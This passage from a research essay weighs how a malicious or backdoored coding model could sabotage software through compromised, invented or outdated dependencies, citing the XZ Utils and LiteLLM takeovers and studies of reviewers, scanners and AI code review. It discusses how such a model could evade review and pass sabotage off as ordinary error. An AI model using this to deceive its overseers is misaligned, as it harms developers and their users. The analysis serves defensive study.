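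Security researchers already sort attacks on packages in much this way. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) has separate branches for creating a malicious package from scratch, giving one a name easily confused with that of a genuine package, and corrupting a genuine package. According to *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), 17 experts and 134 software developers validated the taxonomy. But the taxonomy groups attacks by method, not by how hard they are to catch. It also leaves out old vulnerable versions, because every branch ends in malicious code and the flaw in an old version is usually an honest mistake.

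The table compares the four kinds for an attacker who can already influence what the model recommends, although an invented name can work without that influence.

| Kind of dependency | What else the attacker must control | Is the name new? | Is the danger on a public list? | Can the attacker choose the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New package | A registry account, the package and usually a server | Yes | Not until someone reports it | Yes, through the model's trigger or a check in the package's code |
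| Invented name, registered later | The same, and the attacker must register the name before anyone else | Yes | Not until someone reports it | Only through a check in the package's code, unless the attacker also steers the model |
| Old version with known vulnerabilities | Nothing | No | Yes, from the start | Partly: a trigger can select who receives it, but anyone can exploit it |
| Taken-over package | The genuine project's publishing account or release process | No | Not until someone discovers the takeover | Only through a check in the package's code, because other users install the release too |

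### New names

*DONAPI* (2024), a paper on detecting malicious npm packages, divides an attack into three steps: publish a malicious package, get users to install it, and run its code. Publishing is easy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of the malware on that registry arrives as new packages. Getting anyone to install them is the hard part. Attackers often use a name that people will mistake for another package's, as when `crossenv` imitated the popular npm package `cross-env`. They may also add a suffix or a company's name, as in `twilio-npm`. Ye and colleagues got models to import `matplotlib_safe`, which also has an added suffix.

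The hard part of attacking through a new package is getting developers to install it. A coding model under the attacker's influence can do this by recommending the package, and the attacker can use a trigger to limit the recommendation to chosen victims. But anyone who looks the package up will see that it is new and has few users. The attacker can let it age before adding the malicious code, but waiting won't bring it users.

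An attacker who relies on package names the model invents may have no influence over the model at all, and Liu and colleagues distinguish this method from their own on that basis. The victims are whoever happens to make a request that produces the same error. Until someone registers the name, the package manager reports that no such package exists, and the developer or agent has a chance to correct the mistake. A security researcher might also register the name first to keep criminals from using it.

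The maker of a malicious model could reduce the role of chance by training the model to produce the same made-up name every time, which Liu and colleagues call a targeted package hallucination. This is in effect a new package, but recommending it can be passed off as an ordinary hallucination. Most steering experiments so far used such names or packages the researchers had built themselves, so their success rates are a poor guide to attacks that use genuine packages.

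### Old versions

Recommending an old version takes the least preparation. The attacker doesn't need an account, a package or a server, because the genuine project published the vulnerable release years ago and the registry usually still offers it. The model only has to write an exact version number, or an upper limit that excludes the fixed release. Models also recommend vulnerable versions without being told to. When ten models specified package versions, *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found at least one known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model.

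The danger is also the easiest of the four to look up, and a dependency scanner should flag it on its first run. The attack therefore works best on projects that don't run a scanner, or whose developers get so many warnings that they ignore them.

In most other respects, an old version is more like an inserted flaw than like malware, because the attacker still has to find and reach a program that contains it. Public records of its flaws make it easier to exploit, but they help every other criminal too. The distinction between bad dependencies and bad code is therefore not clear-cut in this case.

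A better-equipped attacker, such as an intelligence agency, could avoid the public list by using a vulnerability it had found in a genuine package and kept secret. A model that recommended the current version would be suggesting a trusted package with no recorded problem and no malware to find. The agency would need a suitable vulnerability in a package its targets could plausibly use, and the plan would fail once someone else reported the flaw. None of the steering studies tested this.

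### XZ Utils

A taken-over package has a trusted name and no public record of problems, but the attacker has to get control of it first. The methods *DONAPI* lists are deceiving the maintainers, reusing stolen passwords, breaking into a maintainer's computer, and exploiting neglect, such as an expired domain name. The best-known takeover took more than two years.

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools found on many Linux systems. Lasse Collin ran the project as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) starts in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless change. Useful changes followed. In 2022 two other correspondents, probably fake identities, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he gradually did. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published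 a release.

The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added a backdoor disguised as test data. The next day's release, version 5.6.0, contained an additional script that built the backdoor into the finished software. That script was not in the public source code, so a careful reader of the source would have missed it. On affected machines, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote logins, without logging in. In Schneier and colleagues' terms, the attacker had excellent control, since nobody without the key could use the backdoor.

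Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor by accident. Logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using too much processing power, and a debugging tool was reporting errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it. He privately alerted Linux distributors on 28 March and told the public the next day, 34 days after the backdoored release. The bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. The flaw received its CVE number only after Freund's report, so a dependency scanner would have had nothing to match until then.

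Jia Tan still had to persuade people to adopt the new release. In the final weeks, Jia Tan and an apparent accomplice asked the Linux distributions Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu to include it. A coding model that recommended the latest version could help persuade people to adopt it, but couldn't control what a distribution ships.

### LiteLLM

The 2026 case took far less patience. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs switch between AI models from different companies, so it often has access to the secret keys for those models. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes them to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had compromised the security scanner Trivy five days earlier.

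The two attacks were connected. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build system ran the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version. The compromised scanner could read the system's stored secrets, including the credentials for publishing on PyPI. LiteLLM was therefore also the victim of a compromised dependency.

A mistake by the attackers led to the discovery of the malicious LiteLLM release. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that a plugin in the coding tool Cursor brought in LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware ran whenever Python started, and each run started Python again, so the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch then investigated. The attackers had uploaded the release straight to the registry, so it had no counterpart in LiteLLM's public source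 code.

PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, so the package was available for about two and a half hours. Dholakia and Jaff put this at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine and published a breakdown of the times. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that period. Here too, the public advisory came after the discovery, and Schaumann (2026) sent it to a security mailing list the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

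This short exposure still did a lot of damage. By August the security firm Hudson Rock had linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Next Web's *Hackers have stopped breaking in. They’re abusing the things developers already trust* puts TeamPCP's total at more than 1,000 packages in under four months. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two men they accuse of belonging to the group. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes a researcher who considered the group not especially sophisticated but quick to use techniques others had published.

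A lucky attacker can avoid even that effort. An attacker took over LiteLLM again in October 2026, and Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the cause to a secret key that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to obtain the login token of an account with full control over LiteLLM's code, and on 21 October published a malicious release, which was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release system built and signed the malicious version, so its valid signature would have falsely reassured anyone who checked it.

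Freund noticed slow logins, and FutureSearch noticed a crash. Neither was reviewing a change to a manifest. Competent attackers might have avoided both faults, and the record can't include takeovers that nobody has discovered. The known lifetimes of 34 days and about two and a half hours may therefore be shorter than is typical.

### What a model would add to a takeover

A developer can't easily time a malicious model to match a package takeover that lasts a few hours. The developer fixes the model's parameters weeks or months before most people use it, and wouldn't know then which release of LiteLLM a criminal group would corrupt. A developer who also planned the takeover could coordinate the two. An outsider could also match the timing by altering the instruction files that an agent reads, since those are easy to change at short notice.

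The model could also leave out version numbers. PyPI compared the 119,000 downloads with LiteLLM's normal traffic of roughly 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. A model that never pins versions would expose its users to every takeover of the packages it recommends. Each manifest entry would look ordinary, since many honest developers also omit versions. But the model's maker would gain nothing from somebody else's takeover unless it wanted general disruption.

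PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the package manager ignore releases newer than, say, three days. It would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM releases, but not the XZ backdoor, which went undetected for over a month. It offers no protection against an old version with a known vulnerability, and it helps against a new package only if somebody discovers the malware during the wait.

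An attacker who takes over a popular package hardly needs the model's help, because thousands of projects already install it and will receive the malicious release whatever the model recommends. This gives the model excellent cover, but it also makes the package a worse target, because every additional user might notice something wrong. An attacker who wants to hit a particular company can have the malware check whose machine it is on before acting. According to researchers at the security firm Aikido, TeamPCP did something like this when it deployed code that wiped machines in Iran. But the code still reaches everyone else, and any of them can inspect it.

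Steering would make more difference with a genuine but neglected package. Someone who glanced at the registry would see an old package with a legitimate history, few existing users would be there to notice and report a compromise, and an attacker might be able to take it over fairly easily. But the name would be less familiar, so the attacker would lose some of the trust that makes a takeover attractive.

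### Scripts from an outside address

A model can make a program load hostile code without using a package. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar describes BadSeek, an altered Qwen model that adds an outside script to the web pages it writes. Training it took 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and Shankar designed it to behave like the original in other respects.

Like a bad dependency, the script has the main advantage of keeping the harmful code outside the project, and it also avoids the registry. It has no package page to inspect and no manifest entry for a dependency scanner to read, and PyPI staff cannot quarantine it. The owner of the address can also send a hostile script to selected visitors and a harmless one to everyone else, whereas a given package file on a registry is normally the same for everyone who downloads it.

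On the other hand, the line that loads the script is in the code the model wrote, as an inserted flaw would be. A reviewer can see the outside address in the diff, and a static analysis rule could flag any address that the company hasn't approved. BadSeek therefore delivers its harm through a dependency, but the tools most likely to catch it are those that look for flaws in code. The script normally runs in visitors' browsers, and the first visitor may be the developer, testing the page before anyone has reviewed the change.

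## What human and automated reviewers notice

If steering users toward a bad package is stealthier than writing flawed code, reviewers should let the package through more often than an equally harmful flaw. The experiment that comes closest to testing this is from research on robots.

### Five developers and a hidden function

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied language models that write short programs to control robots or analyse images. They tampered with the examples a model worked from so that its programs behaved normally until a particular object came into view. The visible part of each program was correct, but the program called a function, `HOI()`, that contained the harmful code.

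The researchers gave 20 of these programs to five Python developers with three to five years' experience and asked whether they contained anything suspicious or defective. The developers couldn't see inside the function, and they flagged none of the programs. When the researchers showed them all the code, they flagged 65%, taking an average of 15.4 minutes per check. An automated tool for finding backdoors in code caught 5%.

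This fits the claim that harmful code is harder to detect in an imported package, but the first result was almost guaranteed because the developers couldn't read the code that contained the defect. But a reviewer who comes across `acme-uploads` can usually download the package and read it, or at least look up its age and publisher.

The second result doesn't measure inserted flaws either. A function that misbehaves when it encounters a particular object is easier to notice than a missing check, which leaves no odd code to read. The developers also knew they were looking for defects, so 65% is probably too high for a subtle flaw in an ordinary review. Every program contained a backdoor, so the test can't show how often the developers would have flagged harmless code.

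Access to a package's code helps only if developers read it. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) surveyed Rust developers and found that they were unlikely to review changes to a dependency before adopting them. In 44 responses, developers described skimming the changes for anything noteworthy, and 29 cited the difficulty of reviewing everything as a reason for not doing more. The survey mostly covered updates to packages already in use, and developers may review a new package more carefully. Still, many reviewers seem to put themselves in the same position as the five developers who couldn't see inside the function.

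### Flawed code that people accept

The evidence is better on how people handle flaws in the code itself. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used an assistant that wrote whole snippets on request, ten used one that completed lines they had started, and ten had no assistant. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both assistants without telling the participants.

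Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a student database and look up a website's internet address. For the encryption task, the poisoned model suggested a fixed key and a weak encryption mode. For the database task, it suggested code that would let an attacker insert commands into the query, and for the address lookup, code that would let an attacker run commands on the machine. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who took it from the poisoned suggestion.

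| Flaw | Snippet assistant | Completion assistant | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Security expertise gave only limited protection. The four specialists with the snippet assistant used its insecure suggestion in 11 of 16 cases, compared with 22 of 24 for the other six developers. These groups are tiny, and the developers were writing code to finish a task, so a colleague reviewing the result might have caught more. Nearly everyone without an assistant also introduced the database flaw, so a poisoned suggestion isn't always to blame.

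In the 14 coding sessions with AI assistants described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One saw immediately that the assistant's code for editing a user profile took the profile owner's identity from the request without checking it, so any user could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The profile flaw is a missing check, much like the missing check on file names in the upload service.

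Neither study tested whether people would accept a compromised package. But if developers accept 70% to 90% of insecure suggestions, as Oh and colleagues found with the snippet assistant, a compromised package can't be much more likely to get past the person who asked for the code. Any large advantage would have to come from getting past a later reviewer or an automated check.

### How closely people review agents' changes

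That later reviewer may not exist. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research reporting that many pull requests from coding agents receive no human review and that the people involved often guide the agent instead of independently inspecting its code.

Where people do review agents' work, the amount of attention depends on the agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared five agents using public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. GitHub Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews and 4.0 bot reviews, while those from Devin and OpenAI's Codex typically got one or two quick human reviews. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the others. They were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, while every other agent's median was below 100.

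These figures probably make review look more thorough than it is. Kraishan had review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's, and the rest may not have been reviewed. The number of reviews also doesn't show whether anyone looked at the manifest or thought about missing checks. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code, but this measures effort, not what they catch.

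How a change is labelled seems to affect its review a good deal. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among 33,596 by coding agents. These took a median of 3.92 hours to review and drew 2.5 comments on average. The others took a median of 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) and drew 1.0 comment. The seven-minute median is largely due to Codex, which opened about two-thirds of all the pull requests and whose ordinary ones took little more than a minute. For the other four agents, the median for ordinary changes ranged from 53 minutes to nearly 13 hours, but security-related changes still took longer for each agent.

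Maintainers merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 77.3% of the agents' other ones. Part of this caution is about size, since the gap disappeared among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions. Maintainers were also warier of agents than of people. They merged 79.2% of security-related pull requests by humans in the same repositories.

A saboteur wouldn't label a change as security work. They would submit the upload service as an ordinary feature, whether the danger was in `acme-uploads` or in the missing check, and reviewers would give it the same attention as any other feature. Siddiq and colleagues report a median review time of 4.36 hours for dependency updates, but that category covers updates that maintainers could recognise as security-related. The figure is a poor guide to how long anyone would spend on a new package that came with a feature.

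### Whether a new package stands out

Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests add a dependency, but the rate varies widely by language. It was 6.1% in C# and 2.8% in Python, but only 0.2% in Go and 0.1% in TypeScript and JavaScript. The last figure represents nine of 7,480 pull requests, which is surprisingly few for languages whose projects rely on many small packages.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* makes additions look much more common. It draws on the same collection of pull requests and counts 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, or about 24,000, are additions. One reason for the difference is that it counts individual changes, and a single pull request can add dozens of packages. But Twist and Zhang counted only 2,128 new dependencies. They covered fewer languages and ignored lock files, which also record indirect dependencies.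 It is unclear whether that explains an elevenfold difference, so new packages may be less rare than 1.3% suggests.

Even if new dependencies are rare, reviewers might not react to them. Maintainers merged 57.4% of the pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 72.5% of all pull requests, but the overall rate includes thousands of Go changes, which were merged unusually often and hardly ever added a package. It is fairer to compare them with changes in the same language that import any library, which are more likely to involve similar work. At those rates, maintainers would have merged about 208 of the 345 pull requests with new dependencies, and they merged 198. In Python, the rates were almost identical, at 65.5% with a new dependency and 65.0% with any library import.

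Merge rates only indirectly measure what reviewers notice, because a reviewer can question a package and then accept it. Still, there is little sign in them that maintainers reject changes for adding a new dependency. The attacker's package might stand out because of its purpose. Agents mostly add testing and development tools, so a package that handles customers' files would be less typical.

Software can detect that a manifest has changed, so an organisation doesn't have to rely on a reviewer's curiosity. In an example from *AppSec Core* (2026), a developer adds an npm package to a web service. The changed manifest triggers 13 requirements from a security manual, including a dependency scan, pinned versions, controlled registries and formal approval of new packages. A missing check on a file name leaves no such signal, because it is an absence of code that can occur in any source file.

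In a company that enforces a rule that new packages need approval, a model trying to avoid attention would do better to write flawed code than to recommend a compromised package. Approval might still be a formality, and a new project may need thirty packages approved in one afternoon, but someone at least has to consider each package's name. In a company without the rule, the evidence on merges suggests that reviewers are unlikely to reject a package because it is new.

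### What scanners and malware detectors catch

Matching names and versions is difficult for a dependency scanner. Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, explain that some databases identify software by vendor and product, while registries use package names, so a scanner has to translate between them. Public warnings also tend to give ranges of affected versions, and tools can interpret the same range differently, such as whether it includes a test release.

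An old version with a known vulnerability is easy to detect wherever somebody runs a scanner. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* identified 924 vulnerable versions among the 37,574 dependencies that agents had added or updated, using only warnings that were public when the pull request opened. A scanner with the same data could have flagged all of them, and a fixed version was already available for about 87%.

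New malware isn't on any list yet, so catching it takes a malware detector, which examines the package itself. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. GuardDog, which follows sensitive data through a package's code to see whether it leaves the machine, caught 89.9% of the malicious ones. IntelGuard, which has a language model compare the code with past cases of malware, caught 93.8% and wrongly flagged 108 harmless packages. Others did much worse, including one that caught 98.7% but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages, so few teams could use it.

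Malicious packages are hard to detect because they perform many of the same actions as honest ones. An honest installation script may need to run commands, and a login library has to read passwords. Guo and colleagues found that detectors flagging every such action overwhelm their users, while those requiring strong evidence of bad intent miss attacks.

Even the good results come from an easy test. Every malicious package in it had already been discovered, and 80.3% made no attempt to evade detection. The researchers also used GuardDog to help find the malicious code when confirming which packages belonged in the test, which may have favoured GuardDog. On average, the detectors caught only about half of the packages that used tricks to resist analysis. They also struggled with packages that check which machine they are on before acting, as malware aimed at one company would.

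Detectors also work outside the laboratory. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, in which a detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day. A registry's staff could manage that workload, but the trial doesn't show how many malicious packages the detector missed.

Detecting a taken-over package is a different task, since most of its code is genuine and only the latest change is hostile. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, gave language models only the new code in each update. The best model flagged all 209 malicious samples and wrongly flagged eight of 2,000 ordinary updates. Only 46 of the 209 were real malicious updates, and the rest were hostile copies of well-known packages. Mild disguises designed to confuse the models could get malicious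 code past them. Wyss and colleagues cite a rate of about 15 updates a minute for npm, so eight errors in 2,000 would mean about 86 false alarms a day across the registry. A company that checks only its own dependencies would see far fewer.

A team that scans package contents has a good chance of catching ordinary malware, but no scan can find hostile code that the publisher hasn't added yet.

### AI reviewers and planted flaws

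Static analysis and AI reviewers examine the project's own code, so they are more likely to catch a flaw inserted there than a compromised dependency. As recently as 2025, though, AI reviewers weren't good at catching such flaws. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave Copilot's review feature code with known vulnerabilities and found that it frequently missed serious ones, including database injection. Most of its comments were about minor matters such as style and spelling.

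By October 2026 the results were very different. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents hide exploitable flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries, then asked other agents to find and repair them. Each attacker had to supply a working exploit, which the researchers ran again after the review, so a reviewer got no credit for a vague warning. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked.

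| What the attacker had | Attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change to write, from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| One change to write, with the genuine fix to copy from | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| A long series of existing changes to hide the flaw in | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| All attacks | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% |

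A malicious coding model answering one request resembles the attacker in the first row, whose attacks the reviewers stopped nearly every time. But a capable model can often work out the genuine fix itself, so the second row is also relevant. A coding agent that works on the same project for months has opportunities more like those in the third row.

Long histories are hard to review partly because there is so much to read. On 143 of the attacks in the last group, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them, but 80% when it read the whole series. Using several reviewers helped because they tended to miss different attacks. Only 28 of the 1,088 got past all three, and a reviewer from another company caught about two-thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed. A second company's reviewer would also be a sensible precaution against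 a malicious model maker, whose reviewing tool might be no more trustworthy than its coding agent.

This test did not cover flaws like the missing check in the upload service. Every planted flaw was a memory error in C or C++, where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and the reviewers had instructions to look for such errors. A memory error is wrong in any program, and a reviewer can often confirm it by provoking a crash. But an AI reviewer may have to guess whether the developers meant to let a user edit a certain profile. The catch rates of 85% to 91% may therefore be too high for flaws that depend on what the developers intended.

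A warning also has to persuade developers to act. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, a significantly lower share than of those suggested by human reviewers. Many of the AI suggestions were presumably routine improvements, and developers may take a demonstrated exploit more seriously.

Better AI review probably still makes the bad package stealthier relative to flawed code, at least in teams that review every change with AI but scan dependencies only by name and version. The reviewer reads a planted flaw when it reviews the change, but the change doesn't include the code of `acme-uploads`. The reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested had no web access, so they couldn't have looked up a package on a registry even if a change had added one.

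That advantage depends on how the team sets up its reviewer. The same kind of agent could download a new package, read its code and check its history before anyone approves the change, and language models already recognise much of the known malware. Apparently, no one has published a test in which an AI reviewer gets a pull request with a malicious new package and the means to investigate it. Such a reviewer would remove much of the concealment a package gets from being outside the diff, but it would have to repeat the check at every update.

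## How far ordinary model errors excuse a bad suggestion

If a reviewer catches `acme-uploads`, or notices that the upload code never checks file names, the model's maker can still reply that the model made a mistake, as all models do. How believable that excuse is depends mostly on how often honest models make the same mistake.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a bad suggestion multiplies the odds that the model is malicious by the probability that a malicious model would make that suggestion, divided by the probability that an honest one would. If a malicious model always leaves out the file-name check and honest models leave it out four times in ten, the omission multiplies the odds by 2.5. If a malicious model recommends `acme-uploads` in nine answers out of ten and honest models do so in one out of 10,000, a single recommendation multiplies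 the odds by 9,000. These figures are made up, but researchers have measured base rates for outdated versions, invented package names and flawed code.

### Outdated versions

An outdated version is the easiest bad suggestion to excuse as an ordinary error. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, ten models answered 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. When the models had to write a version number beside each import line, 36.7% to 55.7% of answers had a known vulnerability. When the researchers asked for a manifest instead, 21.8% to 44.3% did.

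Both ranges are probably too high for typical code, because every question involved a package with at least one recorded vulnerability. The researchers also filled in the newest release whenever a model gave no version. In the manifest test, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of packages, so the researchers must have filled in most of the vulnerable versions attributed to it. The import-line test is fairer here because GPT-5.4 chose 95% of the versions itself. In that test, 46.2% of its answers still contained a vulnerable version.

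Different models also make the same bad choices. Version 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability, made up 75% of the version numbers the models gave for `requests`, and at least nine of the ten models recommended it. A maker whose model recommends it can point out that nearly all its competitors' models do too. The pattern also has an innocent cause, since older releases appear in more tutorials and manifests than recent ones and are therefore more common in training data. The median recommended version came out 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. Most of the vulnerabilities were already public by then, but telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference.

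Other vulnerable choices are less widely shared. The ten most common vulnerable versions account for about 26% of all vulnerable choices, and the researchers seem to have filled in two of them, `django` 6.0.1 and `flask` 3.1.2, as the newest releases. The remaining choices are spread over nearly 1,300 other versions. A single unusual choice therefore proves little, though a model that repeatedly chose the same unusual version would be more suspicious.

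Agents choose vulnerable versions much less often in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* found that 2.46% of the dependencies agents added or updated were vulnerable versions (924 in total), compared with 1.64% for people. These rates cover all packages, not only those with a history of vulnerabilities, and the researchers couldn't tell whether agents and people were doing similar work. Agents' bad choices were harder to repair, since 36.8% needed a major upgrade, compared with 12.9% of people's. But 23.3% of the vulnerabilities people introduced were critical, compared with 12.0% of those agents introduced. An agent's maker can fairly say that the developer might have picked a vulnerable version without any help.

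If honest models recommend `requests` 2.31.0 anyway, a malicious model that recommends it does no extra harm. For the attacker to gain anything, the malicious model has to recommend a vulnerable version that is more useful to the attacker, or recommend a common one more often than competing models do. Both make the model's behaviour harder to excuse as an ordinary error.

### Invented package names

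Two years ago, models often invented package names. *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples and found that 19.7% of the packages they recommended didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A model trained to recommend a particular nonexistent package would also repeat it reliably, so we can't tell sabotage from error by repetition alone.

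In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned in nearly 200,000 answers. DeepSeek's open-weight model, at 4.8%, did about as well as Google's and OpenAI's. The best model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading models seem to have barely improved, although the two studies extracted package names in different ways. A model's maker can therefore still call an invented name an ordinary error.

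Ordinary error remains a stronger excuse for small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named under ordinary settings were invented. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters suggested about 100,000 packages, and nearly half didn't exist. Giving the models information about real packages lowered the Python average to 11.5%.

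Researchers can easily overcount invented package names. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after a recheck against the live registries in November 2026. Many of the names counted as invented came from correct import lines for packages that the registry lists under another name, such as `bs4`, which developers install as `beautifulsoup4`. An auditor who made the same mistake could accuse an honest model.

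Ordinary error is a better excuse for suggesting a wrong package name than for suggesting malware. Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, at least once with malware. If a model recommends an invented name that now leads to malware, its maker also has to claim that an attacker noticed the error and exploited it. This is plausible for a name that the model produces often. The five models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, so suggesting such a name doesn't prove bad intent either.

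### Flawed code for particular customers

Models write flawed code often enough that almost any single example could be an ordinary error. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time ordinarily and 27.2% of the time for the Tibet prompt. At those rates, one vulnerable answer to the Tibet prompt multiplies the odds that the prompt increases vulnerabilities by only about 1.4, so an accuser has to rely on a pattern across many answers.

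CrowdStrike's pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike sent 50 tasks five times each, which gave 250 answers per description of the client. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, and all the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, so about six should pass the usual 5% test by chance. But the significant results included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, and chance would be no more likely to produce significant results for those subjects than for others.

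CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, which involves no deliberate sabotage, is that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. The model would then behave badly when it encountered those words, including by writing weaker code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. The political training certainly affected coding requests, since the model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer.

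Booz Allen covered more models but had fewer usable results. It tested five models on eight coding tasks, with 27 short descriptions of the customer, five longer personas and two languages, repeating key tests up to 15 times. The technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, compared with "more than 2,800" in the main report. Because of refusals, only 1,016 runs received a vulnerability score, an average of about 200 per model, spread over many combinations of task and customer.

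The table gives the change in each model's vulnerability score when the prompt described the customer as a US government agency.

| Model | Country | Change from a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | −18% |

Booz Allen's statement that three of four Chinese models wrote weaker code for the US government counts a 5% change as weaker, though a change that small could easily be noise. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), so Chinese origin alone doesn't explain the results. The comparison was with a neutral prompt, so it also doesn't show whether mentioning any government customer would have had the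 same effect.

The appendix is careless in places. Booz Allen writes there that every Chinese model always refused the politically sensitive tasks about China, but its chart shows a refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek. Booz Allen's commercial interest in testing such models is another reason for caution.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural. A real government employee probably wouldn't tell a model that they work for the FBI, and political keywords alone may change a model's output. Olejnik also saw too little evidence to establish a cause or generalise to all Chinese models. Booz Allen replied that testing with specific context is a best practice.

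Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, found the study credible but thought it implausible that the developers had planted these triggers. He saw them as a side effect of political training and expected the difference to be small in practice. He also answered the complaint about unnatural prompts by pointing out that a coding agent reads a project's existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it. Users of an agent may not control what the model reads, which weakens a Lawfare commentary's suggestion that DeepSeek's users should be fine if they avoid Tibet and similar subjects.

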